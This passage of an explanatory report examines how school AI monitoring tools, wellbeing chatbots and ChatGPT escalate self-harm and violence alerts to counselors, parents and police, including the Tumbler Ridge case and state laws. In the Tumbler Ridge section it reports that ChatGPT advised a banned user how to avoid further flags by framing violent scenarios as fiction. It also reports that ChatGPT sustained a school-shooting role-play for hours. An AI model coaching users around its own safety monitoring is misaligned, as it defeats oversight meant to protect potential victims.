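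Counselors make the best case for accepting false alarms. Chele Pierce, a counselor at Skyview High School in Vancouver, said that an alert lets her build a relationship with a student she may not have met before. The student may come back months later when something really is wrong. But this depends on how the first meeting goes. In Lawrence, security guards took Opal Morris, one of the students now suing, out of class to answer questions about her photographs. She described the start of the meeting as "very formal and very accusatory".

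Gaggle has claimed in marketing to school districts that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself and keeps the workings of its software secret. To count a life saved, someone has to know that the student would otherwise have died, and an alert about a suicidal message can't establish that.

The number is also implausibly large. Spread over six years and 6 million students, it comes to about 16 lives per 100,000 students a year, and more if Gaggle covered fewer students in the early years. That is well above the suicide rate among American schoolchildren, so Gaggle would have had to prevent more deaths than would be expected without it. Gaggle probably counted situations in which a student might have died. Some of those alerts may well have saved a life, but nobody can tell how many from this figure.

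*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2023), a report for the research institute RAND, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. EFF says the report shows that monitoring may do more harm than good, which is a stronger claim than "scant evidence." According to the trade publication K-12 Dive, the report also called the tools a potentially useful way for schools to prevent suicide. The parents, advocates and school staff the researchers interviewed worried about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy.

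In March 2025, AP News still found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduced suicide or violence. FOX 26 looked into Texas districts in February 2026 for *Houston-area districts confirm A.I. monitoring tools on student devices*, but could not establish how often alerts occurred or how many were false.

It would be difficult to study whether monitoring prevents suicides, because they are too rare to detect an effect in one district. Researchers would need to compare suicide attempts or emergency visits before and after monitoring began in many districts that introduced it at different times. It would be easier to study whether students got help sooner. A district could record when each alert arrived, when an adult spoke to the student, whether anyone already knew about the problem, and whether the student was receiving care a month later. Schools could collect the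 same information for an AI tutor from its first day.

Such a study should also measure how many counselors each school has. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, or about $5 per student a year. AP News says the total is roughly the cost of one extra counselor. One counselor couldn't read the writing of 22,000 students, but could talk to some of the students adults already know are struggling. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without the right number of counselors.

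## Alongside in Florida schools: handing a student to a counselor

In Lawrence, Gaggle's alerts often led to an administrator questioning a student. Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot that about 200 American schools use, alerts school counselors, who are better placed to ask what is wrong. Students in grades 4 to 12 open it to talk about breakups, friendships or stress with a cartoon llama called Kiwi, which teaches them ways to cope. They probably write about serious matters more often than students using a math tutor.

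EdSurge reports that one spring, an eighth grader in Putnam County, Florida, typed something into Alongside outside school hours that the software classified as "severe". The alert reached the phone of Brittani Phillips, a counselor at his school, at about 7 p.m. She called the police and spent the evening on the phone with his mother, trying to work out what was going on and how vulnerable he was. By the next school year, he was in ninth grade and made a point of greeting her in the hall. Phillips believes that evening built trust with his family.

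Nobody can know whether he would have come to harm without the alert. But it reached a trained counselor who happened to check her phone and could contact his mother.

### What a counselor has to find out

Self-harm is the clearest case for escalation because the danger can be immediate and the most useful steps happen outside the chat. For *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), the nonprofit Common Sense Media worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare apps with the methods clinicians use. The standard method for assessing risk is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which separates passive thoughts (such as wishing not to wake up) from active thoughts of suicide and covers intent, plans, access to means and recent behavior. A counselor also needs to know who could keep the student safe.

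| Question | What a student can type | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether they want to die | How they sound, and whether the answer changes when somebody asks again |
| Plan | How and when they would do it | Whether they have already started |
| Means | That there are pills in the bathroom | Whether the pills are there, and who can remove them |
| History | Earlier attempts, if they choose to mention them | What the family, the school or a doctor knows |
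| Protective people | Whom they trust | Whether that person is at home tonight and safe to call |

A chatbot can ask all of these questions, and some students may answer it more readily than they would a counselor. Linda Charmaraman, who runs a research lab on young people and media at Wellesley, told EdSurge that students typing to an AI don't have to watch a face for signs of judgment. But a chatbot can't look in the bathroom. It also can't hear a student's voice or see how they move, as Sarah Caliboso-Soto, a clinical social worker at the University of Southern California, pointed out.

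A student who has a plan, the means to carry it out and nobody with them needs emergency care that night. If the risk is lower, the counselor and the student can write a safety plan. The usual method, the Stanley-Brown Safety Planning Intervention, has six steps, including recognizing warning signs, coping alone, turning to other people, contacting professionals and putting lethal means out of reach. Common Sense Media describes restricting lethal means as one of the best-supported ways to prevent suicide, and found that none of the apps it reviewed addressed it. The need to restrict means is also the best reason to call a parent, who can lock the medicine cabinet.

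### How Alongside prepares the handoff

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as it worked in the first half of 2024. Software screens everything a student types for self-harm, suicidal or homicidal thoughts, abuse and harassment. If the software detects a possible risk, the chatbot tells the student it is concerned that they are at risk of serious harm and asks whether that is right.

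A student who answers yes then chooses among thoughts of hurting themselves, thoughts of hurting someone else, fear of being hurt, and concern about another person. The chatbot asks questions from the Columbia scale or a similar one, directs the student to a hotline such as 988, the national crisis line, and helps them write a safety plan. Meanwhile, school staff get an email and a text with the student's worrying message and answers.

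If the student answers no, one of Alongside's clinicians reviews the chat within 24 hours. That is much safer than what Common Sense Media found in Wysa, a consumer app where a student could choose "You misunderstood" and move on to another topic. But a frightened student may say no because they don't want anyone to find out, and 24 hours is a long time if the first message mentioned a plan.

An AI tutor could copy Alongside's first question and have a person check any "no" later. Copying the rest would be unwise, because Alongside has clinicians who write its prompts and review flagged chats, and most tutors do not. A tutor should ask once, alert the counselor and leave the risk assessment to a person.

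Alongside also tells students what is happening during the handoff, which Khanmigo, MagicSchool and SchoolAI don't describe doing. In Common Sense Media's test, the chatbot explained that the counselor would see the answers to its questions but not the earlier chat. It asked whether the student wanted to add a message, and it stayed in the conversation after sending the alert. A tutor could do this too. Leaving out the earlier chat protects the student's privacy but removes context that could help a counselor recognize a joke.

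The chat closes after 60 messages in three hours, and the closing screen directs students to 988 or 911. England's standards don't require this when a tutor reaches its time limit.

Common Sense Media tested Alongside between January and April 2026 with accounts for invented students aged 8, 11 and 15. When the testers simulated a crisis, a real person called the student's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. That speed is impressive, but the testers knew a call might come, so the result doesn't establish how long it takes to reach a parent working a night shift.

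The testers also found that Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counselor looking at the dashboard could have missed it. Common Sense Media doesn't give an error rate. Its institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, though it says companies have no say in its tests or scores.

### Reports of abuse

American school staff often have a legal duty to report suspected abuse, and an alert can trigger that duty just as a written note can. If Khanmigo sent the same disclosure to six teachers, each of them might have to report it.

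Kira Learning's tutor alerts the class teacher, and the company lists both suicidal thoughts and abuse among the things teachers must report. Reporting requirements vary by state and district, but a suicidal student has not necessarily been abused. A school should therefore have separate procedures for the two, particularly because they involve parents differently.

When a student is suicidal, a parent is usually the person to call. But a stepfather who hears that a student has reported him for hitting her could pressure her into taking it back. According to Common Sense Media, Alongside alerts guardians as well as school staff after a severe disclosure. A school should ask whether guardians are still alerted when the student has selected fear of being hurt. Even if students could choose a contact in advance, someone would still need to check who is safe to call.

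Sonar, another school service in the review, leaves this decision to a person. Students text with trained coaches, who get suggested replies from AI but are responsible for every message. In a crisis, staff normally call the emergency contact, but they can decide that a parent is the wrong person to call or that they need to report abuse. In the simulations, the coach also told the student that the call was happening.

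False disclosures make the counselor's job harder. Phillips says that middle school students, usually boys, sometimes type things like "my uncle touches me" to test whether she will follow up. Counselors have to talk to the student before they can safely dismiss such a message as a joke. That takes time, but it also shows the student that someone is listening.

### Nights, holidays and unanswered alerts

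American school counselors serve an average of 385 students each, while their professional association recommends 250, according to KQED's *Should AI Chatbots Help Students With Their Mental Health?* (2025). Phillips serves around 360 middle schoolers. By February of the school year after the 7 p.m. call, she had counted 19 severe alerts from 393 active users.

That is roughly three alerts a month if the school year began in August. One counselor can handle that many if they don't all come on the same evening. It also means fewer than 5% of users triggered a severe alert, since some students triggered more than one. It's unclear from the count how many alerts were real or how many concerns Alongside missed.

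Timing is harder to manage. Sonar told Common Sense Media that 77% of its young users engage late at night or early in the morning. If a student wrote at the start of winter break, the alert could go unread until January. Closing the chat outside staffed hours would prevent this but also remove one of the main reasons for having the chatbot.

Alongside can notify several members of staff, which is safer than relying on one phone, as long as one of them is on duty. If that person doesn't confirm the alert within, say, ten minutes, the system should contact a second. During holidays, the school needs someone outside the school to receive alerts. Common Sense Media recommends that schools ask suppliers for their expected response times and for evidence that they have tested their procedures. A school should also test how quickly its own staff respond to an alert at 9 p.m. and during a vacation.

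Sonar notifies local authorities if it can't reach the emergency contacts. That prevents an alert from going unanswered, but it brings in the police when nobody who knows the student is available to advise them. Phillips had the mother on the phone, so the police could at least have learned from her whether her son was safe.

### ReachOut AI and outside crisis counselors

Gaggle now sells its own chatbot, ReachOut AI. In a press release, Gaggle claims that its own trained crisis counselors are available around the clock and get involved when a student's messages suggest a safety concern. If this works as advertised, a student who writes at 2 a.m. doesn't have to wait for a school counselor to be available.

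An outside counselor can start a conversation quickly but doesn't know the student, her family or which teacher she trusts. The school would still need to take over in the morning. Gaggle's release omits when the school or a parent hears about a concern, how quickly a counselor joins and what the counselor can read. It also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters given Gaggle's record in Lawrence.

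In the release's example conversation, an invented student writes that she could disappear and it would take days for anyone to notice. ReachOut AI replies, "I see you, Heather," and asks what has been making her feel so unseen. It doesn't ask whether she is thinking about suicide, although "disappear" could easily mean that. The company also promises an anonymous space, which is hard to square with using the student's name. Perhaps Gaggle means that other students and teachers can't see the chat. Students need to know exactly who can find out their name, and when.

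Alongside has a similar problem with the word "confidential". Its chats are confidential unless a student expresses a risk of harm or reports abuse or harassment, and Phillips tells students that the chats are confidential until they can't be. That is accurate, but a 12-year-old may not know which statements would trigger an alert. It would be clearer to give examples and name the person who would receive the alert. Privacy experts cited by EdSurge say these chats also generally lack the legal privacy protections of a conversation with a licensed therapist.

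The risk is greater for LGBTQ students. In some states, school staff must tell parents if a student discloses their sexual or gender identity to a counselor. Common Sense Media suggests that apps in those states avoid the subject for now. That could prevent an accidental outing, but it would leave some students without help on the matter that is troubling them.

### Whether students get better

The study by Cohen and colleagues is the main published evidence on Alongside's effects. Some of the team worked for the company, which also collected the data. The researchers followed students at five schools in Texas and New Mexico who had used the chatbot at least once after their introductory session. They used a ten-question survey that scores distress from 0 to 40.

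Among 43 students, average distress fell from 14.33 to 12.42 after one month, a small but statistically significant drop. Among 85 students with results at three months, it fell from 14.67 to 14.05, which could easily be chance. Ten of those 85 improved by a clinically significant amount, nine worsened by as much, and 66 changed by less than that. The researchers note that the three-month survey fell around end-of-year exams.

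Students who were more distressed at the start improved more, from 20.95 to 17.71 at three months. This result covers only 42 students, with no comparison group, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. People who start with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time even without help, because some of them were having a bad week when first measured. More use of the app didn't predict a larger improvement.

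Alongside's press release *New teen mental health report reveals top stressors* (2025) claims that 76% of high-risk students reported no suicidal ideation. This is weak evidence that the app works, because suicidal thoughts come and go, and students may have had a reason to hide them. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, reporting thoughts of self-harm on the survey immediately sent the school a notice with the student's name, so anyone who didn't want another call home could answer "not at all".

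Ryan McBain, a health researcher at RAND, told KQED that Alongside's data was not robust enough and that products for millions of children should have to pass rigorous trials. A trial could randomly assign schools to get the chatbot now or a year later, then compare how soon at-risk students in each group spoke to a counselor. That would also test the handoff, which the distress survey doesn't measure.

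### Small problems and substitute counselors

Phillips makes a good practical case for Alongside. She says it handles "small fires", such as breakups, exceptionally well, which leaves her more time for students close to a crisis. She also prefers it to the district's other monitoring tools, which tended to lead to discipline. Alongside starts at about $10 per student a year, so a school of 400 would pay around $4,000, far less than another counselor would cost.

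Caliboso-Soto accepts AI as a first line of defense in schools with few resources, but wants schools to watch whether students see trained people less often. This is worth measuring because a counselor may first notice a serious problem during a conversation about a breakup, and would lose that chance if the chatbot handled all of those conversations. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Education Week (2026) that school apps can be a helpful part of support but "can't be the only part".

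Constant reassurance can also do harm. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often seek reassurance repeatedly, and treatment teaches them to manage without it. Common Sense Media warns that a chatbot that always reassures them can strengthen the compulsion. An AI tutor could likewise strengthen it in a student who asks 20 times whether an answer is right, and a self-harm alert would not catch that.

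Sam Hiner, who runs the advocacy group Young People's Alliance, worries that students will form one-sided attachments to chatbots. He argues that a chatbot should never tell a student "I'm proud of you", because that suggests it has feelings. A tutor can praise the work instead.

### State limits on AI counseling

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of a counselor, psychologist or social worker. The ban took effect on 1 July 2025. Staff may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and managing records. They may also use it under a policy that the state's education department must write, which must include a way to examine the AI's accuracy and effectiveness.

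A tutor that flags a message and alerts a counselor seems compatible with this law, since the counselor still does the counseling. Alongside is a harder case because it asks students the questions on a suicide risk scale and helps them write a safety plan. That looks a lot like a counselor's work, even if the company doesn't call it therapy.

The law separately prohibits companies from offering AI specifically programmed to provide professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. Self-help products that don't claim to offer such care are exempt from this prohibition, but not from the ban on schools. A Nevada school should get legal advice before buying a wellbeing chatbot.

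California chose a narrower rule. AB 2148, which became law on 30 June 2026, requires public school employees and contractors to be natural persons, and CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026) lists counselors and psychologists among the jobs it covers. Legislators dropped their original, much broader restrictions on educational technology over concerns about how they would work, according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026). The law prevents a school from appointing a chatbot as its counselor but doesn't seem to prevent a human counselor from using one.

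Other states regulate AI therapy in general. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, which followed Illinois and Nevada. Colorado's law has exemptions that matter for schools. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), it exempts self-help and coaching tools that don't diagnose or treat disorders and that clearly disclose they are no substitute for clinical care. Outside the exemptions, a company may not lead users to believe their data is protected much as it would be by a therapist's confidentiality. A supplier that promises students "confidential" chats should check its wording.

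The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that Nevada's law could deny people a safe and effective new treatment. The results so far don't establish that Alongside is a safe and effective treatment. But the law doesn't provide more counselors, and students who lose a supervised chatbot may use ChatGPT instead.

A second Colorado law could produce better figures. From January 2027, chatbot platforms will have to report how often their chatbots flag suicidal or self-harm behavior, according to the press release *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill* (2026). If this covers school products, districts would have a count to compare, but they would still need to know how many flags were correct.

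New York's new law on companion chatbots, also in force from January, could make follow-up harder. It bars them from asking minors unprompted emotional questions or bringing up their health or personal details from past chats, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026). Common Sense Media, by contrast, criticizes apps that keep no record of the previous day's crisis when a student opens a new chat. It isn't clear whether the law covers a school product like Alongside. It would be safest for the counselor to keep the record and ask the student the next morning how they are.

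## OpenAI's reviewers: when a parent, a chosen contact or the police is told

Alongside can hand a student to a counselor because a school pays for both. Many students also study with a general chatbot that no school supplied. Nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). Parents can also set it to open in Study mode, which offers hints and guiding questions. A student who uses it that way has an AI tutor that has no safeguarding lead to alert. OpenAI's own staff review flagged conversations and can alert a parent, a contact the user chose, or the police.

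### The route from flag to recipient

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, scan what users type and how they behave. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's earlier behavior. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for a longer investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

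| | Parent | Trusted Contact | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Teenagers with an account linked to a parent's | Adults who have nominated someone | Everyone |
| Main trigger | Signs of acute distress, or a ban for violent threats or acts | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| What the recipient learns | What they need to keep the teenager safe, without access to the chats | The general reason, without chat details | Not specified |

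OpenAI has a person check the flag before it alerts anyone outside the company. Khanmigo, MagicSchool and SchoolAI don't describe doing this. The reviewer can discard an obvious joke, but knows the student only from what the student has typed.

### Parents of linked teenagers

Parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's since 29 September 2025, when OpenAI published *Introducing parental controls* (2025). If the software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless the parents have opted out. Having alerts on by default is better than Khanmigo's empty list of administrators.

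Parents can't read the chats. OpenAI says in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it shares only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. That information ought to include any method the teenager mentioned. OpenAI would rather send some false alarms than stay silent, according to *OpenAI introduces Parental Controls for ChatGPT*, a summary of the launch by the telecoms company PrimeTel. OpenAI was also preparing a procedure for calling emergency services when it can't reach a parent.

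In July 2026, OpenAI also began notifying parents when it deactivates a linked account over violent threats or acts, and in August it added notices about eating disorders. It is working on alerts for accounts it pauses because a teenager keeps discussing violence, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

If the student who wrote at 9 p.m. about hurting herself had been using a ChatGPT account linked to her parents', they could have been notified that evening, while a Khanmigo alert to her teachers might have gone unread until morning. At that hour, alerting parents is in principle the better design, unless a parent is the person she is afraid of.

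In tests, the alerts often failed to arrive. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October 2026, testers from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a new teen mode in August. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no parent received an alert. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

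The institute suggests that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Reviewers or software may instead have mistaken a new account that immediately raised suicide for a test and dismissed it. Relying on history would be a reasonable way to avoid alerting parents about every anxious remark before an exam, but it would badly fail a student who plainly mentions a plan once, in the first week. Parents shouldn't take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

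After the August launch, ChatGPT also failed to direct the simulated teenager to crisis help in more than a quarter of the conversations that warranted it. Students who register as adults may not get the teenage protections. The testers' adult accounts never switched to them, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

### A contact the user chooses

Adults have had a similar feature since May 2026, when OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact. It would suit university students, who are mostly too old for parental controls. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative. That person gets an invitation describing the role and has a week to accept. The feature stays off until they do.

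If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact and suggests how to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief email, text or in-app message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in with the user. The message links to advice on difficult conversations but includes no chat details or transcript.

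Warning the user before the review is the best part of this design, because the user knows what may happen and can tell the friend personally. But the warning also gives the user time to remove the contact before OpenAI sends a notice. Users can do this at any time, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if they do it at that point.

The short message protects privacy but gives the contact little information. A friend who reads it at 1 a.m. has to decide whether to text or drive over without knowing whether the user mentioned a plan, though they can call and ask. The opt-in requirement is a bigger limitation. A student with nobody to name gets no benefit, and one who first tries to name someone during a crisis must wait for that person to accept.

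OpenAI does not say in its announcement how it chose the one-hour target. An hour is short compared with the 24 hours Alongside allows its clinicians to review a chat after a student denies being at risk. But it is slow for a student who has already taken something harmful, so ChatGPT should display a crisis number while the reviewers read the chat.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Canadian police said she injured about 25 others. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later in February.

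OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). The company's software had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found a breach but no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

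The software had therefore flagged the account and people had reviewed it, so a more sensitive classifier would not have changed the outcome. Some staff also seem to have recognized the danger. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some employees took her accounts of gun violence as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

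The user of the banned account had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall, according to a Mother Jones investigation described in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If so, the target she discussed was not the one she later attacked. With a referral, the police would have known whom to investigate but not where to expect an attack.

After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT advised her there on how to avoid further flags by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. OpenAI had closed the account it was monitoring without telling anyone who could watch her in person. A school tutor that bans a student for violent messages should always alert an adult at the same time.

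### From planning to risk

OpenAI's criterion for telling the police has changed:

- **June 2025:** "credible and imminent planning"
- **By February 2026:** an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing

A person who spends days writing about shooting people can now qualify for a police referral without giving a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the banned account if it discovered the account today.

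But both versions require the danger to be imminent, and the attack came eight months after the ban. If the new criterion covers that account, OpenAI must be reading "imminent" quite loosely, and nobody outside the company can tell how loosely. The April post repeats the criterion but, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out, doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge, so it doesn't explain how OpenAI would apply the criterion to that case.

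O'Leary's letter dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to several months earlier, so OpenAI had probably loosened the rule before the attack. If staff had then rechecked the accounts they had already banned, they might have reported this one in time. Solomon's office says OpenAI has since reviewed past cases. Any school or supplier that lowers its own threshold should also review past cases, starting with the most recent alerts it dismissed.

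### What a looser threshold costs

To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose the software flags 100,000 users for violent conversations, and 50 of them intend to attack someone. A strict rule requires a target, means and timing, while a loose rule requires only that the reviewer find the person frightening.

| Rule | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Others reported | Precision |
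|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Loose | 40 | 10 | 1,000 | 4% |

Under the loose rule, the company wrongly reports only 1% of harmless users, yet 24 of every 25 people it reports to the police are harmless. They would include novelists, gamers and teenagers furious with a teacher. Moving from the strict rule to the loose one adds about 33 reports of harmless people for each additional attacker reported.

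Whether that is worth it depends on how the police respond, which OpenAI can't control. A quiet call to the family might be justified to stop a shooting. Sending armed officers to the home of a 14-year-old who writes horror stories would be much harder to justify, particularly given what happened to students whose schools reported them over jokes.

Two student cases discussed at an internal meeting in summer 2025 show how hard the decisions are, according to Mint. OpenAI had told the police about a student in Tennessee whose chats looked like preparations for a school shooting. It didn't report a teenager in Texas who came home from school and role-played shooting his teachers and classmates. ChatGPT went along with the role-play for hours. The teenager had uploaded a map of his school, pictures of himself holding a gun, and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing.

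The Texas student had not committed any violence that employees knew of, but that doesn't make the decision right, because OpenAI made it without knowing what would happen. A gun and a map of his own school seem like more than enough reason to tell somebody. His principal could probably have learned within a day whether he had access to a gun and whether classmates were already worried about him.

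### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases to the police each year, according to Mint. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, reported 18 incidents to the police from Gaggle's alerts in ten months, so one district contacted the police about as often as OpenAI did worldwide. The comparison is rough because a school hears about many minor incidents, but it suggests that OpenAI's threshold was very high.

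OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the old number. The looser criterion probably explains much of the increase, although more users and better detection would also raise the total. The quarter's total is about one referral for every five million of the billion weekly users OpenAI claims.

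OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots. But it hasn't published how many concerned specific people, how many led to arrests or how many the police dismissed, so nobody outside the company can calculate their precision. The total also can't show how many dangerous users the reviewers decided not to report.

As Rijo notes, the company supports its claim with two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one from Brazil. In the Brazilian case, a 36-year-old farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and ordered not to approach his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

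The objection is fair whether or not the man is guilty. A reader needs both sides of a conversation to tell whether the user raised the violence or the chatbot suggested it. In the Texas case, ChatGPT's replies would have shown that it was helping to write the scene.

Better figures may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its six-monthly Community Safety Reports. It has not promised to include error rates or to break down referrals by country. OpenAI already publishes a count of its reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of them between January and June 2026. The same page lists 28 emergency requests for user data, but these are not referrals, because governments sent them to OpenAI.

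### Ministers, police, privacy and the company

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack. A call might have prevented it, but nobody knows what officers would have done with a report about a mall eight months before the attack. The province's stronger point is that OpenAI gave officers no chance to decide. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the lawsuit also accuses the company of ignoring its reviewers' advice to tell the RCMP.

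Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, wants Canada to change its Criminal Code to make AI companies clearly accountable, which she argues would change how they behave. It probably would, but if a company could be punished for failing to report and never for reporting needlessly, its reviewers would have a strong incentive to report the novelist too. A law would need to address both missed and needless reports.

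The federal government said OpenAI had failed by not reporting the account and threatened to regulate chatbots whose makers couldn't show proper safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. OpenAI now has a direct contact at the RCMP's cybercrime center. Solomon's office said in September that such steps matter but that it would be "premature" to call them sufficient. The RCMP has mostly spoken about its investigation, which was still open in late September. Police also have a practical interest in the reporting threshold, because they must check whatever the company sends.

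At the 2025 meeting, OpenAI's legal team argued for more user privacy, while its investigators pushed for more referrals. The company also warned that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has since apologized for not alerting the police to the Tumbler Ridge account. The concern about distress is still valid, but it is a reason to alert someone more suitable, such as a parent or a school, when involving the police would be excessive.

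More safety may not always mean less privacy. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* accepts that people have used child safety to weaken privacy protections, but questions OpenAI's framing of the two as in tension. Trusted Contact is a decent example of providing some of both. The user agrees beforehand, a few reviewers see the conversation, and the friend is told only to call.

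OpenAI's latest changes rely less on reporting. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question seems harmless, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. For all users, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These limits could make violence harder to plan without sending police to anyone's home. They will also frustrate some students with real history assignments, and a student whose chat is ended still needs an adult to ask why.

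### What a school's tutor can copy

Human review before notification is worth copying, particularly for ambiguous flags. But an hour's wait would be too long for an urgent message during a lesson, when a teacher is a few steps away. A supplier could send urgent flags straight to the school and have its reviewers check the others first.

A tutor should also tell the student before it alerts anyone, as Trusted Contact does. For self-harm, it could suggest how to start the conversation with the counselor. But if the student threatens a classmate, a warning might lead the student to hide the plan or act sooner, so the tutor should alert the school first.

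A parent or class teacher may only need to be asked to check on the student and told of any immediate danger. A counselor or DSL has to judge the risk, so they need the conversation itself, including the tutor's replies, rather than a notice as vague as Trusted Contact's.

A school's AI tutor doesn't need a threshold as high as OpenAI's, because school staff have local knowledge that OpenAI's reviewers lack. The reviewers can't find out whether a student's gun is a toy, whether a violent story is for an English class or whether the parents are safe to call. A counselor at the student's school can often find out by asking. A false alarm sent to a counselor should usually lead to no more than an awkward conversation, which does far less harm than a mistaken police visit. The school can therefore accept many more false alarms and still do less harm overall.

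A company that knows only a user's account may have nobody to alert except the police. That left no one to tell about the Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI's staff found alarming enough to ban but not to report. A school has a counselor, a principal and usually a parent who can look into such a case. The supplier's job is to get the message to one of them, with an agreed way to reach the police if the danger is immediate.

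### Whether companion chatbot laws cover tutors

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. As enacted, the law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity and technical assistance, but doesn't list tutoring.

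That definition depends on what a system is "capable" of, so a supplier should look at what its tutor can do. A tutor that teaches only algebra and keeps no memory of the student between sessions is probably outside it. A tutor with a name and a cheerful personality that can recall a student's breakup from last week could well be covered, even if the supplier calls it a study tool. ChatGPT fits the wording more easily than either.

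New York's earlier companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Its definition is narrower for this purpose, covering only systems that remember past interactions, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a conversation about personal matters. Most mathematics tutors don't do all three. Asking a student whether "I don't want to be here any more" refers to the homework shouldn't count as unprompted, since the student raised it.

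Even a tutor covered by both laws would not have to alert a parent, a counselor, the school or the police. The protocols only require the operator to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many such referrals they made.

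## Health and legal questions: answer, refer or alert

A student may ask an AI tutor whether a lump could be cancer, where to get the morning-after pill or whether a landlord can change the locks. Most such questions don't mean that anyone is in danger, and Khanmigo, MagicSchool and SchoolAI don't list medical or legal advice among their alert categories. Some students need help from a person who knows more than the tutor. But alerting the school to every health question would be a mistake, because a student may ask a chatbot about contraception so that the school and their parents don't find out.

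### Four kinds of question

The topic of a question doesn't determine who should see it. The same topic can come up in homework and in an emergency:

| Kind | Health example | Legal example | What the tutor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum question | How does the liver break down alcohol? | What does the Fifth Amendment say? | Teach |
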